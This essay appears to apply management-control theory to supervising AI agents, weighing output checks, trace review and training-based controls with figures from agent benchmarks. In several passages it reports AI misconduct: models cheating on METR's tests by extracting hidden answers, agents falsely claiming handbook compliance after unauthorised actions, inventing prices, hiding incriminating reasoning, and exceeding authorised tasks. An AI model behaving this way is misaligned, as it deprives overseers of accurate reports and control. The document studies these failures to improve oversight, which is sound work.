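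0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22) = 0.234

The researchers inferred that the other controls make output control more effective because the total, 0.234, is larger than 0.10. But the total will always be larger if managers tend to use the controls together and each control is associated with better performance.

Suppose sales rise by 10% when a manager sets targets, by 10% when he coaches his staff, and by 15% when he does both. Targets and coaching are then partial substitutes, since each adds only five points once the other is in place. But if most managers do both or neither, this method would still classify them as complements. A proper test would compare the effect of targets with and without coaching. Sihag and Rijsdijk explain that too few studies had reported the statistics needed for this test.

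These averages therefore give little guidance to a manager considering a second control. They show that most other managers combine controls, but he will still have to work out what the second control would catch that the first misses.

### Findings that depend on human nature

All of this evidence comes from people managing people, and some of it depends on traits that AI agents may not have. Eisenhardt's prediction about uncertain sales is the clearest example, because it assumes that workers dislike risk and want compensation for bearing it. An AI agent has no wages to lose in a bad month. Eisenhardt notes that if workers do not mind risk, the choice between the controls depends on what each costs to measure. This prediction was the weakest of her four results, so removing it weakens her theory only slightly.

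The result for clan control carries over much less well to AI agents. The studies behind it asked about things like social meetings and a feeling of community in the team, which probably help by making people care about their work. Sihag and Rijsdijk also counted selection and training as clan control, and these do have counterparts for AI agents, since a developer can train a model to follow certain values and a company can choose between models. But the figure of 0.32 combines selection and training with the social meetings, so we can infer very little from it about what selection and training would achieve by themselves, let alone for software.

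Motivation may also account for part of the benefit of the other controls. Sihag and Rijsdijk argue that a manager who takes an active part in the work shows commitment and wins it in return, and that people free to choose their own methods work harder toward a target. An AI agent presumably responds to neither. The practical benefits should remain, such as a clear target for the worker and fewer errors when everyone follows a sound procedure. These studies don't show how much of the measured effect that would be.

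Other findings, which depend mainly on the limits of the person in charge, seem more likely to carry over to AI agents. A manager who does not understand the work cannot write good instructions for it, whether the worker is a person or a program. Floor area no longer matters when software can record every step in a trace, but the number of workers per supervisor still matters because someone has to find time to read the traces. A senior manager with a hundred teams of agents will probably find it as hard as Ouchi's managers did to pass down anything other than numbers.

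Some managers in the 1975 study collected output figures because they needed evidence to show others, and some managers of AI agents will do the same. For example, the head of a software department who has to justify her spending on agents can report how many code changes they merged last quarter. That number is accurate and easy to obtain, and it will probably satisfy the finance director, even if half of the changes fixed the agents' earlier mistakes.

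## Testing whether the output can be measured

A manager who wants to rely on output control should ask six questions about the work, because a figure that satisfies the finance director is not enough. The questions are best taken in order, since a cheap way to check for a good result is useless if nobody agrees on what a good result is.

### What is the output?

The manager should first name what he will judge. If an agent answers complaints, for example, he could judge its replies, the number of cases it closes or customer satisfaction. He also has to answer Thompson's question of whether the people who depend on the work want the same thing from it. The finance director may want small refunds, while the head of customer service wants customers to come back.

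The best evidence on judging AI work comes from tasks for which someone had already settled whether the output could be measured. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that OpenAI built with professionals from 44 occupations who averaged 14 years of experience. The professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a price quote or an investigator's report, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Experts rated 89% of the published tasks as well specified. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

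*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that GDPval's tasks involve none of the usual back-and-forth about what a client wants. A department that spends half its time finding out what to produce will probably be harder to judge than GDPval suggests.

### Do competent judges agree on its quality?

GDPval's graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They saw the request and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked them. This took over an hour per comparison on average. The researchers scored each comparison as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if he preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They then calculated the agreement between two graders as

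agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Expert human graders averaged 70.8% agreement. Two graders tossing coins would average 50%, so the experts' agreement was only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

The judges agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. This is reassuring for a manager who wants to catch terrible work, but less so for one who has to choose between two good agents. It also suggests that judges will agree less as agents improve.

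A manager usually cares more about whether he can use the work than about whether a person would have done it better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the new expert thought the AI's version was better.

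OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the humans agreed with each other, and it did worse on the output of OpenAI's own strongest models. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used other AI judges on the same 220 tasks. Three judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, and the main one matched human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%. The judges' agreement with each other is even weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes.

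The result also depends on how the manager asks people to judge the output. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one meant to be better 67% of the time, and each comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes. When they scored documents against expert-written checklists, the scores favored the one meant to be better only 54% of the time, and each document took 4.7 minutes.

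However, the better documents were also longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' success above chance. Length may be part of quality in legal work, since a thorough answer covers more points. But a manager who relies on such comparisons may end up choosing agents that write more rather than better.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that an automated judge was, on average, 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders. A manager could allow for that by raising the pass mark. But the correlation between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores was only 0.54, and changing the pass mark can't correct differences in how they ranked the work.

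### What does the measure leave out?

Even when judges agree perfectly about the part of the work they can see, an employer may do better not to reward it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, but teachers are also supposed to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for high scores may make teachers work harder, but it also draws their time away from what the tests do not measure.

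If the teacher does not mind risk, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = B₁ − (B₂ × d)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of another hour spent on basic skills, B₂ is the value of another hour spent on creative thinking, and d is the number of hours of creative teaching the teacher gives up for each extra hour on basic skills. Suppose the two hours are worth $30 and $40. If the teacher gives up half an hour, the best bonus is $10. If she gives up three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative and the bonus should be more than $30.

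Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful he is. They assumed that any time the builder spends on finishing sooner is taken from the time he spends being careful, and that the job is worthless if he takes no care. A bonus for speed then leads the builder to stop being careful, so the homeowner should pay a fixed amount. A fixed payment works only because they also assumed that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

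An AI agent could neglect unmeasured work much as a worker on a bonus might, even though it earns no bonus and has no free time to protect. Its developer may have trained it to raise a score, and a manager who always keeps the highest-scoring agent will favor whatever raises that score. The fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended has no obvious counterpart for an agent, but they also advised giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and strongly rewarding only the first. A manager could do something similar by judging one agent on how accurately it fills in product data and having a second, more closely supervised agent write the descriptions.

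Sometimes a manager cannot interpret a score without looking at how the agent earned it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this problem when measuring the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

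GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
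|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a long horizon. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having detected the cheating, since any it missed would have counted as success. Judging the model only by whether it passed would have given an estimate of more than 270 hours.

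A manager often uses a passed test as evidence that an agent can do similar work elsewhere. If the agent passed by finding the answers, the pass is not evidence of that. Some shortcuts don't spoil the result. If an agent finds a supplier's address in an old email instead of searching the web, the manager still has the address.

### When does the result arrive?

Delays matter more with agents than with employees because agents work faster. If an agent sends 200 price quotes a day and customers take 30 days to notice a mistake, it will have sent 6,000 quotes before the first complaint. The manager may also have switched to a newer model by then, in which case the complaints are weak evidence about the one he is using.

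A manager can judge an earlier result instead of a later one, but needs to know how well the earlier one predicts the later one. For example, a customer may cancel a sale weeks after the agent records it.

A later result is not always a better measure. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief may lose because of bad facts or the judge's preferences, and a weak one may win because the law clearly favors its side. An experienced lawyer may learn more about the agent from reading the brief today than from the verdict in two years.

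### Can it be credited to one agent?

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that each task should be the responsibility of just one worker. They also warned that when people split their time between individual projects and team projects where nobody can tell who contributed what, rewarding them for the individual projects will lead them to neglect the team. Groups of agents raise the same difficulty. If one agent gathers the figures for a report, another writes it and a third checks it, the manager cannot tell from a bad report which of them to replace.

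With software, though, the manager can run the same task again with one agent changed, which is rarely possible with people. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task. Repetition also helps separate skill from luck, which can decide how a single decision turns out. But it only works for tasks he can safely repeat, which include drafting a contract but not negotiating with the same customer.

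An agent's contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. Zeinali and colleagues compared the work of GLM 5.2, an AI model, with that of experts working alone and experts using AI. The model matched or beat the experts using AI only about half as often as it did those working alone. A company whose staff already use AI should therefore compare a new agent's work with what those staff produce now. Otherwise, it will credit the agent with improvements that the staff's use of AI has already brought.

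### What does a check cost?

An expert took an average of 109 minutes to check a GDPval deliverable for the first time, at a cost of $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task himself. Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how much time an expert saves by trying an AI model once, checking the result, and redoing the task himself if the model's version is not better than a human's:

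expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

The model's own time is negligible, so trying it saves time only if its win rate is above 109/404, or about 27%. GPT-5 won 39% of the time. It produced deliverables about 90 times faster than the experts, but once checking and redoing are included, an expert using it finished only 1.12 times faster than one working without AI. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it was slower than not using AI. These estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

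RAND, a research institute, reports that its best automated grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. But the average errors of RAND's automated graders were between 9 and 25 percentage points, so a manager who uses one needs to know how much bad work it will accept.

In an invented example, agents produce 1,000 deliverables, 100 of which are bad, and an automated judge wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The table shows what happens if the judge catches 80% of the bad ones and if it catches only 50%.

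| | Catches 80% of bad work | Catches 50% of bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work it flags | 80 | 50 |
| Good work it flags | 90 | 90 |
| Share of flagged work that is bad | 80 of 170 (47%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |
| Share of accepted work that is bad | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 50 of 860 (5.8%) |

Even the better judge is wrong about more than half of the work it flags, because good work is much more common than bad. The manager should therefore have someone check flagged work before he throws it away or blames the agent. At GDPval's $86 per check, this would cost $14,620. Checking the other 830 deliverables would cost another $71,380 and catch at most 20 more bad ones, so it would be worthwhile only if each of those did more than about $3,570 of damage.

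The weaker judge flags 140 deliverables instead of 170. If agents learn to produce the kind of bad work that a judge misses, the manager will see fewer flags and may think the agents have improved. To find out whether they have, he needs people to check a random sample of the work the judge accepted. A sample of 100 would contain about two bad deliverables with the better judge and about six with the weaker one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so he would need to check several hundred.

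### Passing, failing and passing in part

Entering scanned invoices into a company's accounts produces output that can be measured. Two clerks would agree on the right figure for each entry, and a clerk can check the entry against its invoice the same day. Checking costs much less than a missed error is likely to cost. If only one agent makes each entry, the manager also knows which agent made a mistake.

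Work fails this test if competent judges do little better than chance at rating it, if the result comes too late for the manager to act on it, or if the agent can raise its score by sacrificing something important that nobody measures. One failure is enough, however well the work does on the other questions. For example, a museum that uses an agent to write to its donors can count the letters and the gifts. But some gifts will arrive decades later in people's wills, and an agent that pesters donors for money now may lose the museum those gifts.

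The output of a lot of work can be measured only in part. A manager may be able to check that a translated manual contains every measurement and safety warning, but not whether it is pleasant to read. He can reject translations that fail the check, but the highest-scoring one may not be the best. The output of work like METR's coding tasks is also only partly measurable, because the manager can trust the score only after someone has looked at how the agent earned it.

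The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error would do. A company might accept a rate of 2.4% in its product descriptions, but a hospital could not accept that rate in its drug doses.

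## Testing whether the process is understood and can be observed

A manager who uses behavior control must know which steps lead to a good result (process knowledge) and be able to see which steps the worker took (observability). The two are easy to confuse because many workplaces, like Ouchi's tin-can plant, have both.

Some processes are understood or observable, but not both. A doctor knows how a patient should take a course of antibiotics, but she isn't there to see whether he skips a dose. She needs a way to observe more, such as counting the pills left in the bottle. A chess club can film every move a grandmaster makes and still be unable to write rules for playing like him, so more film would not help.

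### What traces change

AI agents make work much easier to observe but not much easier to understand. If an agent did the buying for Ouchi's boutique, the manager could read a trace of every catalog it opened and every dress it rejected, but he still wouldn't know why some dresses sell and others don't.

The first step that looks wrong in an agent's trace may not have caused its failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such steps do. They gave a coding agent 150 programming tasks, with eight attempts at each, and studied 47 failed attempts at tasks it sometimes completed. They restarted the agent many times from different points in each failed attempt and counted how often it then succeeded. In one case, a file search had turned the agent toward the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts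 from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it.

Four AI models then read the traces and named the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of their 188 answers picked the step where it fell the most. That step was usually an unremarkable action, like opening a file, and in 35 of the 47 attempts it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. A person with a software background also read some of the traces. The researchers tested ten of the steps this person named, and at five of them the chance of success did not fall.

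The readers' job was hard because many failures have no single cause. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over several steps. In simulations, even the restart method found the exact step only 28% of the time. A manager who reads a trace and forbids the step that looks wrong will often forbid something harmless.

### What traces leave out

Since nobody can read every step, a manager has to decide how closely to look. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a research group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. She would lose the time she hoped to save if she approved every action, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may not notice that the agent told a journalist about unpublished work.

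The reasoning an agent displays may also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its visible reasoning.

An agent's summary of its own work is even less reliable. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow long handbooks, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Many of these statements cited the sections the agent had violated. In one human resources task, the agent should have held a request to remove an employee and referred it to a person. Instead, it revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure to colleagues, then reported that it had completed the required actions.

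Some failures produce no error message either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined agents working for a simulated airline and found that 78% of the observed failures silently left the airline's database wrong. The booking software carried out any properly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbade. A supervisor who skims such a trace for error messages will find none, but one who knows the policy may spot the forbidden request.

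When several agents share a job, the user may see even less. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that users have only a partial or indirect view of what each agent does. A manager should therefore ask for each agent's record of its actions and compare it with the company's own records. He can use the agents' explanations as clues, but not as proof.

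### Running the test

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a furniture shop. The manager starts the test by writing down the rules. The agent must find the order, check that the furniture arrived within the last 30 days, look at a photograph of the damage, refund the card the customer used, and ask a person about any refund above $200.

He has to spell out more for an agent than for a new employee. Baum and colleagues point out that employees absorb an organization's purposes through training and conversation, and that an agent may not. He should also mark which rules are mandatory, because the list can get long. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into rules and check the agent's traces against them. For an airline agent, AgentPex produced 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about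 the order of its steps. The instructions behind such lists range from checking a customer's identity to avoiding subjective comments.

The manager then asks whether an agent that followed every rule to the letter, with no judgment of its own, would be sure to produce a good result. For example, a customer asks for a $150 refund because a table arrived scratched, and the next day asks for another $150 for the same table. Each refund is below $200, so the agent pays both without asking anyone, for a total of $300. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which work passes every check on its individual steps but still breaks the policy. More accurate checks on each step would not help, because the problem is visible only when someone looks at the steps together.

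The manager can fix this rule by applying the limit to the total for each order. If he can close every such gap he finds, he probably understands the process. He does not understand it if he writes rules like "choose dresses that will sell", which only restate the result he wants. A newcomer could not follow that rule without already knowing how to do the job.

Next, he reads a random sample of traces, including some from jobs that went well. A small sample can be misleading, because an agent that breaks a rule in 3% of its jobs will still produce 100 clean traces in a row about 5% of the time. AgentPex can check far more, since it takes a little over two minutes and costs about two cents per trace. Of 58 runs in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the task, AgentPex found that 48 broke at least one rule. The most common breach was writing to the customer and using a tool in the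 same message. Somebody still has to deal with what AgentPex finds, and Sharma and colleagues warn that people who receive a stream of trivial alerts will stop paying attention to serious ones.

Finally, the manager checks whether breaches predict bad results. Suppose he reads 400 traces and finds 19 wrong refunds.

| What the agent did | Refunds | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the delivery date | 360 | 9 (2.5%) |
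| Skipped the date check | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Used the customer's name | 300 | 14 (4.7%) |
| Did not use the customer's name | 100 | 5 (5%) |

The date check seems to matter and the customer's name does not. The manager should also look at the nine wrong refunds for which the agent did check the date. If the agent broke no other rule in those cases, the manager has probably left out a rule.

The date check may matter less than it appears from the table. Perhaps the agent skips it mainly when an order's records are messy, and messy records lead to wrong refunds anyway. To find out, the manager can rerun those 40 cases on a copy of the shop's system that forces the agent to check the date. If the agent still gets ten wrong, skipping the check did not cause the errors.

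Real agents' rule breaches predict failure, but not very well. Sharma and colleagues scored 424 customer-service traces on how well the agent's replies followed the rules. In a random pair of one failed run and one successful run, the failed run has the worse score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some failures left errors in the database that the conversation did not show.

Looking at different kinds of failure separately also helps. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, found that agents opened an average of 29.3% of the relevant handbook policies. In runs that failed because the agent misapplied a policy's criteria, the average was 18.5%, so requiring agents to open the handbook might prevent some of these failures. In runs that failed because the agent made something up, the average was 66.4%, so more reading would probably help less.

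If breaking a rule never leads to a bad result, the rule may be pointless, unless following it is itself the product, as in much compliance work. The manager's measure of a bad result may also be too narrow.

### Successes that hid violations

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) shows how much a narrow measure can miss. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customers, who made requests such as changing a flight or returning goods. Each agent had the company's policy and tools to look up and change the company's records. The benchmark scored a run mainly by whether the company's database ended in the right state.

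The researchers tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents and ran each task four times. They then used GPT-5 to apply four integrity checks to the transcripts.

| Check | What the judge compared | A violation from the airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the company's rules | The agent changed a flight's destination, which the rules forbade |
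| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the rules and the actual rules | It described a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did and what it did | It promised to transfer a customer to a human and never did so |
| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent gave and the data it had received | It said that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. |

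GPT-5 also judged whether the agent had respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A violation on any of these six points disqualified the run. The next table shows the effect.

| Agent and task | Successful runs | Successes that hid a violation | Tasks completed in all four trials | Tasks completed in all four with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
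| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

A shop that judged the agents by results alone would have preferred Mistral-Large-3 to Kimi-K2-Thinking, because Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often (68% compared with 61%). But Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded without a violation in 27% of its runs at the shop, compared with 16% for Mistral-Large-3.

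In one case, an airline customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade his ticket from basic economy to economy. The agent told him he had paid $131 and the new ticket would cost an estimated $200, although it had not looked up the new fare. He agreed to pay the $69 difference from his gift card. The agent made the change, but the actual fare was $340, and the system took $209 from the card. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database contained the upgrade and the other changes he had asked for.

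Cao and colleagues say the agent also invented the $131, because the airline's records showed a payment of $161. But $340 minus $131 is the $209 that the system charged, so $131 may have been the fare before some extra. The agent also reported the $209 afterward, and the simulated customer did not complain. Even so, the agent was wrong to charge him three times what he had agreed to.

An airline could catch this mistake by comparing the price each customer accepted with the price charged, which would require the conversation but not the rest of the trace. The same is true of many other violations, because what an agent tells a customer is part of its output. In the airline tasks, false statements about policy or data made up 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations and 55% of Mistral-Large-3's. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the benchmark measured too little of the output than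 that companies must supervise every step. The case for watching the steps is stronger for GPT-5, whose most common violation was doing something the policy did not allow.

### How far to trust these figures

The judge was GPT-5, a language model that judged its own runs as well as those of other models. It may have favored its own, though GPT-5 also had the most successes by the benchmark's own scoring. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen judgments (89%). The researchers also checked by hand all 131 airline runs that the benchmark had passed and the judge had flagged, and they agreed with the judge on 124 (95%). False alarms therefore cannot explain much of the airline result. But because this check covered only flagged runs, it does not show how many violations the judge missed. The researchers did not check the shop's runs in the same way.

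The scoring was also strict, since misstating a baggage allowance failed a run just as overcharging a customer did. Requiring four clean runs out of four made the standard stricter still, because an agent with a 70% chance of a clean run on every task would meet it only 24% of the time. The results therefore don't show that these agents are useless to a company that can tolerate minor errors.

Some of the faults were in the benchmark. One simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking, which the policy permitted. She accepted, but the simulation ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight. The judge marked it down for failing to do what it had promised. The benchmark counted the run as a success because nothing in the database had changed, and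 would have counted it as a failure if GPT-5 had made the booking.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) also found hidden violations, without relying on a language model to write the rules. Two of the researchers independently worked out the required procedures for telecom support tasks from the policy and the support manual, then settled their differences. The system they tested, which was designed to guide an agent through such procedures, reached the right result in 142 of 160 runs, but it had not followed the required procedure in 52 of those 142 runs (37%).

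## Choosing a control when both tests pass or both fail

When work passes only one of the two tests, the manager uses the control that goes with that test. When it passes both, either control would work, so he has to choose. When it fails both, he has to rely on something else.

### Choosing the cheaper control

When Ouchi advised choosing the cheaper control, he counted the cost of a failure as well as the cost of checking, which is why he preferred behavior control for the Apollo program. A manager should therefore compare

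total cost per task = cost of checking + (failure rate × loss per failure)

where the failure rate is the share of tasks that still go wrong after the check.

Suppose an agent fills in customs forms for a company that ships parcels abroad. A clerk can compare each finished form with the invoice, which costs $2 per form and leaves 1% of the forms wrong. A specialist can instead read the agent's trace to check how it classified and valued the goods, which costs $10 per form and leaves 0.1% wrong.

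| Loss per failure | Output control | Behavior control |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2 + $1 = $3 | $10 + $0.10 = $10.10 |
| $889 | $2 + $8.89 = $10.89 | $10 + $0.89 = $10.89 |
| $10,000 | $2 + $100 = $102 | $10 + $10 = $20 |

The specialist costs $8 more per form and prevents nine more failures in every thousand forms, so the two controls cost the same overall when a failure costs $8/0.009, or about $889. A wrong form might cost the company $100 if it delays a box of T-shirts, and $10,000 if it delays a machine part that a factory is waiting for. The company should check the finished form for the T-shirts and the trace for the machine part, even though the same agent fills in both forms.

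The company could also check nothing, or check both the form and the trace. If 10% of the forms are wrong before any check, checking nothing is cheapest when a failure costs less than about $22. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest skipping elaborate delegation procedures for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, because the overhead may exceed the task's value.

Using both checks costs $12. If the clerk and the specialist miss mistakes independently of each other, only 0.01% of the forms stay wrong, and using both is cheapest once a failure costs more than about $2,222. For the $10,000 machine part, the total cost would be $13 instead of $20. But if the clerk misses every mistake the specialist misses, her $2 check catches nothing extra.

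All of this assumes the clerk sees the form before customs does. Nobody could have corrected a lost Apollo capsule, so checking the output would have helped only the next mission. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it or deleting a database. If the agent sent its forms straight to customs, the clerk would find mistakes too late to prevent the damage, and the failure rate under output control would be the full 10%. Even at a loss of $100, output control would then cost $12 and behavior control $10.10, and the break-even loss would fall from $889 to about $81. The specialist would have to follow the agent while it worked, because reading its trace the next day would also be too late.

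Managers rarely know their failure rates this precisely. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 0.1%, they would need to carefully audit about 3,000 tasks and find no failures. But they need this precision only near the break-even point. If behavior control left 0.5% of the forms wrong, the break-even loss would rise to $1,600. That would change the right choice for a $1,000 loss but not for a $10,000 one.

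### Who bears the risk

Output control can also cost more because workers want to be paid for bearing risk, a point Eisenhardt took from agency theory. Suppose a recruiter finds a suitable candidate in half of his searches, and the rest fail through bad luck. An employer could pay him $1,000 for every search or $2,000 for every success. The average is the same, but most people would prefer the certain $1,000, so the employer might have to offer $2,200 per success. That averages $1,100 per search, including $100 for the risk.

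The premium disappears if luck doesn't affect the results or if the worker doesn't mind risk, and Eisenhardt's comparison then depends only on measurement costs. The comparison leaves out the damage from failures, so a manager who considered only measurement costs would always choose the $2 check over the $10 one, regardless of what the parcel contained.

AI agents seem to need no such premium. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a theoretical study of personal AI agents, assumes that agents are risk-neutral, but this is a simplification rather than a finding about real agents.

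The company saves the premium, but it now bears all the risk. A recruiter on commission shares the loss when a search fails, whereas a company often pays for an AI agent even when it fails. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that many AI contracts charge by the token (a word or part of a word that the model processes). This pricing also rewards needlessly long answers. The company's people may also face legal consequences. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be liable for what the agent does.

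A risk-neutral agent may still ignore some of the company's losses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives a mathematical example of an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. When it has little time left with the user, the assistant chooses an action that could do serious harm, because nothing that happens after the user leaves affects its score, including the damage the user still has to deal with. A manager should watch an agent's steps more closely when the worst losses would not affect the score its developer trained it to raise.

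A company can ignore its customers' losses in the same way. Suppose a wrong customs form costs the shipping company $50 in apologies and paperwork and the customer $2,000. Counting only its own loss, the company would choose output control, at $2.50 per form instead of $10.05 for behavior control. If it counts both losses, behavior control is cheaper, at $12.05 instead of $22.50.

Averages also don't show when the losses arrive. Suppose the company files 10,000 forms a year and loses $500 on each wrong one. Output control is cheaper on average and leaves about 100 wrong forms a year, which cost $50,000. The company can probably afford two wrong forms a week. But if a new tariff confuses the agent and all 100 errors happen in the same week, a small company may run out of cash. It might reasonably pay for behavior control even though each loss is below $889.

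It could also ask the agent's vendor for a warranty. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* lists warranties, credentials and performance histories as signals that help principals tell good agents from bad ones. A vendor that knows its agent often fails will presumably charge a lot for a warranty or refuse to offer one.

### What clan control would require of an AI agent

Suppose a charity has to choose 20 of 200 youth projects to fund. It won't know for years whether the projects helped anyone, and nobody knows which features of an application predict success. This work fails both tests, so Ouchi would recommend clan control. The table shows the four things a clan relies on and the nearest equivalents for an AI agent.

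| Part of clan control | How the charity does it with people | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | It hires people who already care about its work | The developer tests a model before releasing it, and the charity chooses between models |
| Socialization | Newcomers absorb its values from colleagues | The developer trains the model on written values |
| Ceremony | Meetings and customs reward the right attitudes and remind people of them | The charity repeats its values in the agent's instructions |
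| Stable membership | People stay for years | None, if the developer keeps replacing the model |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is an example of selection. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model showed less "laziness" when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions, much as an employer might with a hard-working candidate who lies about his work. Its decision shows that a developer will sometimes reject a model for its conduct, even one it had planned to sell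 within weeks.

The closest equivalent of socialization is the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to produce training data and to rank the model's responses. According to *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), the company replaced an earlier set of instructions partly because Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. In the new document, Anthropic explains the reasons for its instructions. The charity would want to explain its reasons to a new employee too, because no list of rules could settle 200 different applications.

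But these are Anthropic's values, not the charity's. Ouchi distinguished a clan, whose members share the values of one organization, from a profession, whose members share values across many organizations. A trained model is more like a member of a profession. It may be honest and careful, like a newly qualified nurse, without knowing what this charity considers a good youth project.

The charity can state its view in the agent's instructions, so the agent gets the same reminder every time it starts work. Ceremonies also reward people who show the right attitudes, but an agent has no standing among its colleagues to gain or lose. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* argues that an agent acts as a reviewer because of its prompt, tools and permissions, not because it belongs to a profession. To test whether an agent's surroundings still matter, *Workerville* suggests keeping the model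 and task the same, changing organizational conditions such as group norms, and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. If it does, something like ceremony might work on agents, though they might also pick up bad habits from the group.

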